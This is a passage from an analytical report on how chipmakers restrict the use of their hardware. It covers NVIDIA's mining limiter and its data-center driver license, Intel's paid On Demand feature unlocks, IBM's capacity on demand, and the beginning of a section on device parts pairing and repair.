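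Miners kept using graphics cards, and about 20 million cards were still mining just before the Merge, by Gregable's figure. In April 2022 Tristan Gerra, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, estimated to CoinDesk that mining accounted for about 35% of consumer demand for graphics cards worldwide. NVIDIA said it had "limited visibility" into the question. TechRadar's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in the last two years* gives a rough figure for miners' spending. If it is anywhere near right, NVIDIA's sales of CMP cards came to less than 4% of that spending, though the $15 billion covers every brand and a longer period.

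The limiter also might not have reduced mining much even if nobody had got around it. Ethereum paid out new coins at a roughly fixed rate, however many cards were mining, and miners shared them in proportion to their speed. Suppose the network pays out $1,000 a day and a card costs $2 a day to own and run. Miners will keep adding cards until there are about 500, because at that point each one earns only what it costs. If NVIDIA halves the speed of all 500, each card still does one five-hundredth of the work and earns $2, so miners want as many cards as before.

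A limiter can put miners off a particular card only by making it worse than the other cards they could buy. In spring 2021, miners could choose the RTX 3090, older GeForce cards, rival makers' cards or CMP instead of the limited RTX 3060, so people waiting for an RTX 3060 may well have found one more easily. But gamers wanted most of those other cards too, so part of this relief came from shifting the shortage to other gamers. CMP cards could have drawn miners away without doing this, but they sold poorly. As NVIDIA limited more GeForce models, miners had less reason to avoid any particular one.

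After the Merge, TechPowerUp concluded in *News Posts matching #Ethereum* that the limiter had not helped and that only the cryptocurrency crash and the end of mining brought prices down. This is a little too harsh, since the limiter did cut mining earnings on many new cards by a third to a half for about a year. But there isn't good evidence that gamers got noticeably more cards as a result.

### Gamers or profit?

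NVIDIA always said publicly that the limiter was meant to get cards to gamers. The best evidence of what its managers wanted comes from an earlier boom. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, and NVIDIA launched its first graphics card for miners, the P106-100, on June 19, 2017, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025).

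The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, later examined that period. It found, in an order of May 6, 2022, that senior managers had said internally that they wanted to "capture the cryptomining demand". They also wanted to shelter the gaming business from miners and protect the supply of cards for gamers. NVIDIA launched mining cards as a result. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order covers events more than three years before the limiter, but the SEC gave both motives in the same sentence, and the 2021 plan looks very much like the 2017 plan, except that NVIDIA added a lock.

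The SEC's complaint was about disclosure. In two consecutive quarters of 2017, NVIDIA's gaming revenue was 52% and then 25% higher than a year earlier. Its sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the demand. Analysts kept asking about this because sales to miners could vanish whenever the price of ether fell. NVIDIA told investors about the mining cards it had sold but not about the effect of mining on sales of gaming cards, which gave the impression that the effect was small. It paid a penalty of $5.5 million.

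This suggests that the limiter had a commercial use largely unrelated to the price of a CMP card. NVIDIA could not track which GeForce cards went to miners, but it could record sales of mining cards as sales to miners. Moving miners to their own product would have made gaming revenue steadier and easier to explain. That was probably worth more to NVIDIA than the $550 million, given that its gaming business took in $12.5 billion in the same year. This motive also helps explain why NVIDIA, whose 2018 GeForce license made a special exception for blockchain processing, was trying to keep miners away from GeForce three years later.

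For most of 2021 the two motives didn't conflict, because gamers and NVIDIA both wanted miners to buy something else. The gamers who lost out were those who had hoped to earn back part of the card's price by mining when they weren't playing.

NVIDIA's two possible motives, helping gamers and protecting its own sales, conflicted over what would happen to the cards after mining ended. Miners then sold large numbers of used GeForce cards, which helped gamers but hurt anyone selling new ones. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* reports that hundreds of thousands of mining-only cards also became surplus, and that their owners threw them out or sold them second-hand. Those cards hardly competed with new GeForce cards because they had no display outputs. Gamers lost little if, as NVIDIA said, the chips in them had never met GeForce specifications. But if some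 of the chips could have gone into gaming cards, NVIDIA had protected its later sales at gamers' expense.

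## How does NVIDIA keep consumer GPUs out of data centers?

NVIDIA relies mainly on a contractual clause in its driver license to keep consumer GPUs out of data centers, whereas it used a technical lock against miners. Some technical limits and real differences between its consumer and data center chips also help. Under the first version of the clause, the driver was "not licensed for datacenter deployment, except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". The clause covered GeForce cards and the more expensive Titan cards, which many researchers used.

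Reports differ on when NVIDIA added the clause. In early January 2018, The Register's *Nvidia: Using cheap GeForce, Titan GPUs in servers?* (2018) dated the change to the previous few days, because Google's cached copy of the license from December 31 did not contain the clause. But the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet had described the clause to its customers on December 21, in a notice that TechPowerUp republished in machine translation. Sakura dated the change to November 30, 2017. That date is more likely to be right, since Sakura could hardly have described a clause that didn't exist yet, and Google may have cached an outdated copy.

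### What counts as a data center?

The license does not define "datacenter". An NVIDIA spokesperson conceded to The Register that there are many types, and described them as typically larger deployments, often in server racks, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the GPU company Lambda, guessed that a small rack in an office server room would not count and that a warehouse full of servers would. Many university clusters fall between the two.

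NVIDIA said it had not designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat and round-the-clock work of a data center. Its Tesla data center cards came with a three-year warranty for such work and a guaranteed supply. These are real advantages, but they don't explain the exception for blockchain, since mining farms also pack cards closely together and run them day and night. *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) suggested that NVIDIA may have seen cryptocurrency as a bubble and been happy to take short-term sales from it, while its long-term interest was in selling expensive chips to AI customers.

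A technician at a medical research facility told The Register that if NVIDIA had only been worried about cards wearing out, it could have excluded data center use from the warranty. The technician said most institutions would accept losing the warranty, but the clause exposed researchers to legal threats. Much of the researchers' data, the technician said, did not need the precision of a Tesla card.

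NVIDIA responded that it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial uses, or research uses below data center scale, according to DatacenterDynamics. It did not write this into the clause. It advised anyone unsure about a planned use to contact its enterprise sales department, which sold the more expensive cards.

### The letter to Sakura

The only publicly known case of NVIDIA enforcing the clause is Sakura's. In April 2017, Sakura had begun renting out GPU servers by the hour, from 267 yen (about $2.50) for a machine with four cards (Sakura Internet, *さくらインターネット、「高火力コンピューティング」を時間課金で提供開始*, 2017). It hoped to attract students, researchers and startups. The cheaper servers used Titan X cards, and Sakura promoted the newer version as better value. It also offered Tesla cards to customers who wanted more precision, memory bandwidth and reliability.

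After changing the license, NVIDIA wrote to Sakura, arguing that downloading the new GeForce driver onto the Titan X servers infringed its copyright, specifically its exclusive right to make copies. Sakura consulted experts and, to avoid trouble for its customers, temporarily stopped accepting new rentals of those servers, but it kept renting out the Tesla models. The dispute doesn't seem to have reached a court, so NVIDIA apparently needed only a letter to get at least this suspension.

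NVIDIA had good reason to base its claim on the driver. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, decided in May 2017, the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, whatever restrictions it attaches to the sale. A chipmaker therefore can't use its patents to control where a buyer installs a card. But the driver is a separate copyrighted work that NVIDIA licenses rather than sells. Without it, the card is of little use for computing, as owners who tried the open-source Nouveau driver found. NVIDIA can therefore restrict how owners use their cards by attaching conditions to the free driver download.

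### The current license

The February 2025 driver license goes further than the 2017 clause. It drops the blockchain exception and forbids customers to use the driver for commercial hosting. This covers a business like Sakura's wherever its servers are, so NVIDIA no longer has to prove that they are in a data center. The license also covers the GeForce driver only on cards that the user owns. Customers must supply information that NVIDIA reasonably requests to check their compliance, and they lose the license if they take part in a lawsuit against the company over the driver.

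Even so, rental services such as Vast.ai and RunPod have openly offered GeForce cards by the hour for years. They may have private agreements with NVIDIA, or NVIDIA may not think they are worth pursuing.

### Would a court enforce the clause?

No court appears to have ruled on the clause, but American courts have decided similar cases. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone database cheaply to the public and charged businesses more. The license in the consumer box allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. A federal appeals court held him to the license, partly because he could have returned the product after reading the terms. It also recognized that the seller needed the restriction to charge two prices.

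A company that buys GeForce cards for a data center today is in much the same position as Zeidenberg. A company that bought its cards before November 2017 has a better argument, because NVIDIA had not yet announced the condition. The Lambda post concluded that such a company could keep using drivers released before the change. That would work only for a while, since new cards and much new software need newer drivers.

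NVIDIA would prefer to sue for copyright infringement rather than breach of contract, because copyright law makes it easier to get an injunction. But a breach of contract does not automatically infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court held that players who used a bot in the game *World of Warcraft* broke its terms of use but did not infringe its copyright, because the bot neither copied nor altered the game. NVIDIA's case would be stronger than Blizzard's, because installing a driver requires copying it.

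The customer could reply that US law allows the owner of a copy of a program to make the further copies needed to run it. But in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the same appeals court decided that customers don't own their copy if the seller only licenses it and significantly restricts how they may transfer and use it. NVIDIA's license does all of that. The customer's best remaining argument may be that these cases concerned programs people wanted for what the programs themselves did, whereas a driver is a free accessory to a machine they have bought. A judge might well be reluctant to let the license for a free accessory restrict how customers use the machine.

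European law is less settled. The EU's Software Directive lets someone who lawfully acquires a program copy it as needed for its intended purpose, unless a contract provides otherwise, and NVIDIA would argue that its clause does. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that sells a permanent license can't stop the customer from reselling that copy. The ruling helps people who resell software, but not necessarily someone who wants to use NVIDIA's driver in a data center.

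National contract law may protect customers better. German courts can strike out standard terms that are surprising or unreasonably one-sided, even in contracts between businesses, and they interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them. Because NVIDIA doesn't define "datacenter", a university with two racks of servers could benefit from that rule. It would hardly help a company with a warehouse full of servers, since the term clearly covers that case.

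A large American hosting company that installs a current driver on new GeForce cards would probably lose a legal dispute with NVIDIA. A university might win, but it would have to pay for lawyers. The 2025 license sends most disputes to an arbitrator in California unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days. Either side can still ask a court for an injunction to protect its intellectual property, which is the remedy NVIDIA would most likely want. A big cloud company also has a commercial reason to comply, since it needs NVIDIA's goodwill when it orders thousands more chips.

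### Limits in the driver and the hardware

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. For years, GeForce drivers for Windows stopped working when they detected a virtual machine. Linux users got around this with a setting that hid the virtual machine from the driver. NVIDIA lifted the restriction with driver version R465, and on March 31, 2021, a user wrote that the setting was no longer needed (Kozicki, 2021, *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*).

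NVIDIA enabled GPU passthrough on GeForce cards but kept the limit of one virtual machine per card at a time. Anyone who wants to divide a card among several virtual machines needs a professional or data center model, according to the NVIDIA text quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*. The change therefore helped people who wanted to play Windows games on a Linux computer, but gave cloud companies little reason to buy GeForce.

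Customers who buy the right card may still have to pay for software to share it between virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Software License Agreement* for businesses covers this software and NVIDIA's AI software for companies, and one of the license types it lists is a subscription for each GPU. NVIDIA may suspend the software if a payment is late, and the software may collect data to check compliance with the license. The card would still run with an ordinary driver, but NVIDIA already has a way to charge repeatedly for a function of hardware that the customer owns, and to withdraw that function from customers who don't pay.

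A second limit affects direct data transfers between GPUs in the same computer. An AI model too large for one card can be split across several, which must then constantly exchange results. In a direct transfer, one card reads the other's memory; otherwise, the data has to go through the computer's main memory. When owners of paired RTX 4090 cards reported that NVIDIA's own tests were failing, the company replied that the card did not support direct transfer and that future drivers would stop reporting that it did (*Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*). It gave a similar answer about the RTX 5090 in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, and named its professional and data center lines as the ones that have the feature.

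At least part of this limit is in the software, because hobbyists have restored direct transfer on the RTX 4090 with a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* describes doing the same with two RTX 5090s, but a language model ran only slightly faster on them. A test on one machine can't show how much other users lose, particularly those with more cards or with programs that exchange more data.

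NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, carries up to 900 gigabytes per second on an H100, about seven times as much as the slot that connects a card to the rest of the computer. Some earlier GeForce cards had a slower version. *Jensen Confirms*, a post by btarunr on TechPowerUp's forum, reports Jensen Huang's confirmation that NVIDIA removed NVLink from the RTX 40 generation. A driver can't restore the missing connector. For someone training a large model on hundreds of GPUs, the lack of NVLink is probably a better reason to avoid GeForce than anything in the license.

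### What the barrier is worth

When NVIDIA introduced the clause, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 and a Tesla V100 cost more than $9,000, according to The Register. Based on card prices alone, the V100 was the better buy only if it could do the work of about 13 GeForce cards.

Some customers would have bought the V100 even without a clause barring GeForce cards from data centers. Many scientific simulations need double-precision arithmetic, in which the V100 performed about 7 trillion operations per second and the GeForce 1080 Ti 0.355 trillion. One V100 therefore matched about 20 1080 Tis at this arithmetic, and it cost less than buying that many.

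By NVIDIA's specifications, the V100 was only about a quarter faster than the gaming card in single precision, at roughly 14 trillion operations per second against 11 trillion, although The Register wrote that it was far ahead there too. A laboratory that needed only single precision could match a V100's speed with gaming cards for under $900. It would have saved close to $8,000, even after paying for extra electricity and server space. For neural networks, the V100's advantage was somewhere between those for single and double precision, because it had new circuits for multiplying matrices that could make it several times faster if the software used them. The clause mattered most to customers whose work ran well on a gaming card, such as the medical researchers who complained about it.

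NVIDIA's data center chips still sell for far more than its consumer GPUs. NVIDIA launched the consumer RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. The H100, a data center chip from the previous generation, has commonly sold for around $30,000, about 15 times as much.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 at launch | around $30,000 | – |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 times |
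| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 3.35 | 1.9 times |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | about 210 | about 990 | 4.7 times |

The H100 doesn't offer close to 15 times as much on any of these measures. A customer might still pay the difference to fit a model on one card instead of three, or to connect many cards by NVLink. But a company whose models each fit easily on one RTX 5090 gets little for the extra money, and NVIDIA needs the license to keep that company from buying gaming cards.

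NVIDIA now builds into its chips some of the product differences it once enforced with locks. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) described floating-point performance as the main difference between the GeForce and data center lines for years. In 2013 the GeForce GTX 780 Ti used the same chip design as the Tesla K40, but NVIDIA restricted its double-precision speed, which made it a damaged good. The GTX 1080 Ti, by contrast, had a chip with few double-precision circuits, so there was hardly anything to unlock. The data center chips' larger memory and matrix units are also physical differences. Designing separate chips gives NVIDIA a barrier that hackers can't remove, and it doesn't have to use chip area for circuits that most gamers will never need.

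### The terms that keep programs on NVIDIA chips

The data center clause sorts NVIDIA's customers into two groups. The company's terms for CUDA, its platform for writing programs that run on GPUs, make it harder for either group to leave NVIDIA. The *End User License Agreement* (2025) allows developers to use the CUDA toolkit only to write applications for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. It also lets NVIDIA end the license if the company decides, at its sole discretion, that continued use is no longer commercially viable.

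A program written for CUDA can run on another company's chip in two ways. Its developers can adapt the source code and recompile it, and both AMD and Intel offer tools for this. Or a user who has only the finished program can run it through a translation layer, such as the open-source ZLUDA, which converts the program's instructions for the other chip as the program runs. The second way is easier for users because they don't need the developers' help.

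NVIDIA's CUDA terms forbid reverse engineering the toolkit's output in order to translate it for a rival platform. The clause had been in the online license since 2021, and NVIDIA later added it to the files installed with CUDA 11.6 and newer versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024). Tom's Hardware thought the clause might be aimed at the translation layer ZLUDA and at Chinese chipmakers that offer to run CUDA code, but could not tell whether NVIDIA was responding to them or acting in advance. It considered recompiling CUDA programs perfectly legal. The clause was still in NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025) for CUDA 13.0.

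The business agreement is stricter. Customers may not reverse engineer the output of NVIDIA's development tools for any purpose, replace parts of the licensed software with other programs that implement the same programming interfaces, or use the software to develop competing products. They also may not publish most performance tests without permission, which makes it harder for other buyers to compare NVIDIA's products with a rival's.

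American courts have disagreed about licenses that tie software to its maker's hardware. In *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), an appeals court found that a maker of telephone switches misused its copyright by licensing its operating system only for its own equipment, because this hindered a rival that wanted to sell compatible parts. But in *Apple v. Psystar* (2011), another appeals court allowed Apple to restrict its Mac operating system to its own computers, since competitors could still write their own systems. ZLUDA's situation differs from both, because it replaces NVIDIA's libraries and runs programs that mostly belong to other people. A company that buys such a program and runs it through ZLUDA may never have accepted NVIDIA's toolkit license.

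The EU's Software Directive allows people to decompile a program when this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it, and no contract can take that right away. The developers of a translation layer could argue that this right covers their work. But a cloud company choosing chips for the next five years may not want to depend on software that NVIDIA's license forbids, even if the prohibition might fail in court.

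## Why did Intel's paid feature unlocks fail?

Intel has twice sold processors with working parts switched off and offered to switch them on later for a fee. It dropped both schemes and doesn't seem to have said publicly why. The first, in 2010, was for people with cheap home computers. The second, in 2023, was for companies buying servers. It probably failed because Intel charged extra for functions few programs used yet, while AMD sold competing processors without such fees.

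### The $50 Pentium upgrade

The Intel Upgrade Service began with one desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. The owner paid $50 for a code, typed it into an Intel program and restarted the computer. The code turned on extra cache, which is fast memory inside the processor, and hyper-threading, which lets each core work on two streams of instructions at once. Consumers reacted badly, according to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023).

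The code was poor value for anyone who planned ahead. At the start of 2010, Intel's wholesale price was $87 for the Pentium G6950, which was very similar to the upgradable chip, and $113 for the Core i3-530, which was slightly faster and already had both functions. Choosing the i3 cost about $26 more, roughly half the price of the code. The remaining likely buyers were people who already owned the cheap computer, had found it too slow, and didn't want to open the case and change the processor.

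Intel extended its paid upgrade service to three newer processors in 2011 and ended it soon afterwards. On those processors, the unlock code also raised the clock speed. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* wrongly describes the service as limited to a single model.

### What Intel switched off in its server chips

The second attempt became public on September 24, 2021, when Intel's David Box submitted a driver for Software Defined Silicon to Linux, the operating system that most servers use. The kernel developer Greg KH (2021) replied with comments the next day. Intel later renamed Software Defined Silicon to Intel On Demand and launched it in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Of the 52 new models, 36 could take paid upgrades.

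Most of the upgrades involved accelerators, circuits that do one kind of job faster than the processor's ordinary cores. Intel said one of them made the RocksDB database up to three times as fast as on the previous generation of processors. ServeTheHome's reviewer counted how many models came with each accelerator switched on in *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*.

| Function | What it does | Models with it on at purchase |
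|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | compresses and encrypts data | 44% |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | distributes work among cores | 44% |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | speeds up database queries | 40% |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | moves data between memory, storage and network | 100%, but 73% had only one unit |
| Software Guard Extensions | keeps programs and data in encrypted areas of memory | 37% had the maximum size, 512 GB |

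These percentages count models, so they don't show what share of the chips Intel sold had each function.

Customers bought the functions in bundles. The smallest bundle listed in Supermicro's *Intel® Built-In Accelerators* turned on one analytics accelerator, and the largest turned on twelve accelerators of three kinds. A separate license raised the limit on encrypted memory to 512 GB. With the fifth generation of Xeon, Intel added licenses for managing groups of storage drives.

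One reader pointed out in LWN's *Comments on "Thoughts on software-defined silicon"* (2022) that the disabled sections could not simply be faulty ones, because any section a customer might later pay to switch on must have passed its tests.

### Loading a license

A customer could have the functions activated at the factory, and then had nothing to do. To add them later, the customer followed a procedure that Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) sets out for its servers:

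1. The customer orders an upgrade and receives an authorization code by email.
2. The customer reads the processor's permanent identification number and enters it on Lenovo's website, together with the code and the server's model and serial number.
3. The website generates an activation key for that one processor, and the customer loads it with the server's management software.
4. The customer switches the server's power off and on again, after which the function is available.
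5. The customer can also send Lenovo a report of the processor's new state, though this is optional.

Box (2021) explained to Linux developers that activation takes two pieces of data. The first is a certificate containing a key, which the processor stores in memory that survives a loss of power. The second is the license. The processor uses the stored key to check that the license is genuine, then changes its own configuration.

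According to Intel's technical documentation, a license contains its type, its own serial number, the identification number of one processor, and codes for the functions to turn on. A license copied to a second processor wouldn't work because the identification number wouldn't match, and changing the number would invalidate the signature. Guessing wouldn't work either, because the processor limits the number of failed attempts between restarts.

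The documentation says the stored key belongs to the OEM, the company that builds the server. This suggests that Intel let companies such as Lenovo approve licenses with their own keys, under a certificate that traced back to Intel. If so, On Demand already let someone other than the chipmaker issue permissions, an arrangement a regulator might want. Intel would still have had final control, as the chipmaker does in Petrie's design.

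Researchers cite On Demand as a precedent for licensing AI chips, but its published license format, unlike Petrie's, has no field for an expiry date. A processor with a one-time license never needs to contact anyone again, and nothing in the format would disable the licensed function if Intel closed the licensing service.

### Metering and attestation

Intel sold the functions under two models, activation and consumption. Activation customers paid once, while consumption customers could turn functions on and off and paid according to use. Intel listed only three providers for the consumption model: the server makers HPE and Lenovo, and phoenixNAP, which rents out servers.

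Intel built a meter into the processor to allow charging by use. The processor can produce a meter certificate with its identification number, a master counter of how long it has been powered on, and a separate counter for each metered function. The counters normally advance once a second, so if the master counter rose by 2,592,000 between two readings, the processor was on for 30 days. If the QuickAssist counter rose by 259,200 in that time, the provider would presumably bill for three days. None of the published fields records which programs the customer ran or what data they handled.

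A second document, the state certificate, lists the licenses stored in the processor and marks which are valid. Its count of licenses can only go up, which makes it harder for an owner to hide an earlier license.

The customer's own software reads both certificates, so a customer could edit the meter readings before passing them on. Attestation guards against this because an altered reading won't match its fingerprint. It works much as it does on the H100, except that the fingerprints cover the two certificates instead of the processor's software, and the request usually comes from a security chip elsewhere in the server.

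The design also has to work when the seller can't reach the machine. HPCwire noted that Intel may have no access to servers on a customer's premises, which makes it hard to switch functions on and off there. A signed meter reading lets the seller trust the usage figure, but someone still has to send it. This may be partly why Intel offered pay-per-use only through companies that already managed or rented out servers for their customers.

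### How On Demand ended

On November 10, 2025, Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand, according to TechSpot. Archiving makes a repository read-only, but it doesn't deactivate licenses or show when Intel stopped selling them. Phoronix later noticed the change and found that Intel had also removed most of the related pages from its website. Some remained, including a support page, last reviewed on February 9, 2026, that still described the fifth generation's On Demand accelerators.

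Intel probably made the decision much earlier. Killian reported in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the next generation, Xeon 6, doesn't have On Demand. Intel began selling Xeon 6 in June 2024, only seventeen months after it launched On Demand, and must have settled the design before then.

Intel seems to have published no sales figures for On Demand and no reason for ending it. TechRadar wrote that few customers adopted it and that large cloud companies showed little interest, but gave no source for either claim. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* called it unclear whether the program ever succeeded. The best evidence that it sold badly is that Intel dropped it after two generations, because companies rarely abandon a profitable fee that costs little to collect.

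### Was it too much trouble?

Judging by Lenovo's instructions, On Demand looks tedious to use. Every processor in a server must have the same functions, so a company upgrading 1,000 two-processor servers needs 2,000 keys and has to restart every server. A customer with several keys for one processor must install them in the order it obtained them. When a processor fails, the customer has to read its identification number before removing it, then request a new key for the replacement. This could be difficult if the processor no longer works at all and nobody recorded the number.

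Still, this burden can't have been decisive. A large customer could write a script to do most of the work, or order servers with the functions already active. Lenovo's customers were also used to buying features through its licensing website, since the company had stopped sending authorization codes by post in January 2017, six years before On Demand. One LWN reader noted that data centers already track licenses for their network switches and other equipment.

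Deciding what to buy was harder. Jim McGregor, an analyst at Tirias Research, told HPCwire that companies would find it awkward to go back and work out that they needed a particular accelerator. He thought business customers would take several years to get used to the idea. They would also have to check whether their software could use the accelerator, and perhaps install a version that could.

### Did large buyers have anything to gain?

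McGregor expected pay-per-use to suit cloud companies best, because they already charge their own customers by the minute. But that also gives them a reason not to want it from Intel. A cloud company can buy processors with every feature enabled, rent out the accelerators at whatever price it likes, and keep the difference. If Intel also charges by use, it gets part of that income.

Large buyers can also bargain. One LWN reader described working for a hardware company that, more than ten years earlier, unlocked features with signed certificates. In every product cycle, all the companies that built its hardware into their own products negotiated to have every feature included in the price. End users therefore hardly ever installed a certificate, and the reader concluded that the locks mainly gave salespeople something to concede. This is an anonymous account of a different company, but Intel's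 biggest customers could presumably have demanded the same. If they did, On Demand would have earned money only from smaller companies, which had less use for the accelerators and fewer engineers to adapt software to them.

### Resentment

Many people disliked the idea. Tom's Hardware reported that the main complaint was paying twice, since the accelerators were already in the processor the customer had bought. Some LWN readers worried about what might come next. One imagined a processor that dropped to a lower grade whenever its owner stopped paying $5 a month.

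Other readers defended Intel. One argued that nobody is cheated if Intel states clearly what the buyer gets, and found it strange that people accept high prices until they learn the product contains something extra. Another said that chipmakers had always sold one design at several prices, and saw no real difference between restricting a chip in the factory and restricting it in software.

This second reader had a point, because Intel had sold server chips with permanently disabled functions for years, and businesses bought them. If unusable circuits alone had put them off, they would have objected to those chips too. A paid unlock made the practice more visible by putting a price on the disabled functions.

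Intel seems to have offered customers very little on price to offset their resentment. A damaged good, meaning a product with some features deliberately disabled, normally sells at a discount, but ServeTheHome saw none on the Xeons. It compared On Demand to charging a premium for a razor because it can take premium blades. Intel also hadn't published license prices at launch, so customers couldn't work out in advance whether buying a basic chip and upgrading it later would save money.

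### The competitor down the road

AMD didn't charge for unlocking features on its Epyc server processors, which run the same programs as Intel's. Customers would therefore pay Intel no more for a key than it would cost to get the same result another way. If a faster AMD processor or a plug-in accelerator card would do the job for an extra $500, a $600 key was not worth buying. ServeTheHome thought Intel's QuickAssist accelerator was especially vulnerable to competition from plug-in cards, and expected some customers to use Epyc chips to fit their work onto fewer servers.

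The reviewer guessed that Intel had planned On Demand when it still had more than 97% of the server market. That would explain the scheme, which suits a company without close rivals. By 2023 Intel was losing customers to AMD, and its accelerators were one of the few advantages it could advertise.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told HPCwire that those circuits also took up space on the chip that could have held more cores. Intel paid to manufacture the circuits whether or not the customer bought a license. Suppose they add $20 to the cost of a processor and a license brings in $200. Intel then needs at least one customer in ten to buy a license to recover the expense. AMD could use that space for cores, which speed up nearly every program.

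### Too few programs

Intel's main argument for On Demand was that customers buying a server might not know whether their software would ever use the accelerators. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, said customers could wait to pay until their software was ready.

But developers had to write that software, and the locks gave them less reason to. Suppose a database company would have to spend $1 million to make its product use the analytics accelerator, and would earn an extra $50 for each processor with the accelerator enabled. If its customers have 40,000 of the new processors and the accelerator is enabled on all of them, the company would earn an extra $2 million, so it does the work. If the accelerator is enabled on only 40% of them, the company would earn $800,000, which is less than the work costs, so it doesn't. Customers with locked processors then have no reason to buy a key,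 because they have no software that would use the accelerator.

A commenter on the ServeTheHome review pointed this out at launch, calling the accelerators' failure a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another recalled that when Intel introduced the MMX and SSE instructions in the 1990s, it put them in every chip, so developers knew what they could rely on. The locked graphics cards in the earlier example didn't have this problem, because an unrestricted card was worth the same to a data center no matter how many gamers had restricted ones.

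Charging for the accelerators discouraged customers from using them, which probably did more damage than the paperwork or the bad feeling, and cost Intel more than the license fees. A customer that has adapted its software to QuickAssist would have to adapt it again to move to a rival's card. ServeTheHome observed that cloud companies sell such services at a discount for this reason. Intel could have gained some lock-in by giving the accelerators away, but it charged for them to segment the market.

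### Why IBM's customers pay

IBM has built a lasting business on much the same practice. It makes mainframes, the large central computers on which many banks, airlines and governments keep their main records, and commonly delivers them with more processors than the customer has paid for. The firmware starts only those the customer is entitled to use. When a customer orders another, IBM supplies a new configuration record, and the processor usually starts without interrupting the machine's work. Customers can also buy processors that run below full speed and pay later to make them faster.

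Some of the extra capacity is temporary. On/Off Capacity on Demand lets a customer turn on more processors for a busy period, up to about double the capacity it owns, and pay by the day. Capacity Backup lets a customer pay in advance for the right to run reserve processors for up to 90 days if another of its sites fails.

Mainframe customers had long paid for capacity that IBM controlled, because for decades most of them leased their machines. One LWN reader's employer leased a 1970s IBM 370/148 and could get more memory by paying a higher monthly fee to have a jumper, a small electrical connector, moved. The reader wasn't troubled by this, since the company was renting the computer anyway. Buyers of a Xeon own it, which makes a fee to unlock its features harder to accept.

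IBM's customers also get processing capacity that their existing programs can use at once. A bank that needs to process more payments at the end of the year can turn on another processor and run the same software on it. Dormant processors are useful even before anybody pays for them, because the machine can switch one on when an active processor fails.

Some customers would not want all the capacity even if it were free. IBM and other companies charge for much of their mainframe software according to the capacity of the machine, so running every processor could make a customer's software bill much larger. However, IBM sets many of those software prices, so the lock partly protects customers from a cost that IBM created.

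The last reason is that Intel's customers could easily switch suppliers. A company that objected to On Demand could buy AMD servers and run the same software. IBM's mainframe customers have had fewer options since around 2000, when Amdahl and Hitachi stopped selling compatible machines, and a bank that wanted to leave IBM would have to move decades of programs to a different kind of computer. NVIDIA's customers are somewhere in between, since those with years of work built on CUDA would find it harder to leave than Intel's customers did.

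## How does parts pairing tie repair to the manufacturer?

Parts pairing ties a component to one device by serial number or key, so a replacement works fully only with the manufacturer's approval. Even after fitting a sound part correctly, an owner may need the manufacturer's software to finish the repair. Intel's customers could respond to an unwelcome lock by buying AMD servers next time, but a farmer whose combine harvester stops mid-harvest needs that machine repaired. Apple has loosened pairing on its phones since 2024. Deere & Company, the largest maker of farm machinery in the United States, agreed in 2026 to give farmers repair software that it had kept for its dealers.

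### How a device rejects a part

The details vary, but pairing usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the component an identity. This can be a serial number in a small memory chip or, for a sensitive part such as a fingerprint sensor, a secret key.
2. The maker records which components belong in which device. It keeps the record in the device, on its own server, or both.
3. When the device starts, it reads the component's identity and compares it with the record. A part with a key must also prove that it holds the key, so copying a serial number isn't enough.
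4. If the identity doesn't match, the device shows a warning, turns off some functions or refuses to run.
5. Somebody with the maker's repair tool can add the new part to the record. The maker decides who gets the tool and which parts it accepts.

Some parts pairing has an ordinary engineering purpose. Individual cameras and screens vary slightly, so the manufacturer measures each one at the factory, and the device uses those measurements to correct the part's output. When a part is replaced, the device needs the new part's measurements.

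The repair company iFixit tests for pairing by swapping parts between two new phones of the same model. All the parts are genuine, so poor quality can't explain any function lost after the swap. Missing calibration data might explain it, but the maker could fix that by letting anyone load the data.

### What Apple restricts and what it has loosened

Apple pairs the iPhone's battery, screen, cameras and face or fingerprint sensor. In early 2016, a software update disabled phones that independent shops had fitted with a new fingerprint sensor, and the phones showed only "Error 53". Apple apologized and released a fix that revived the phones but left the new sensors switched off.

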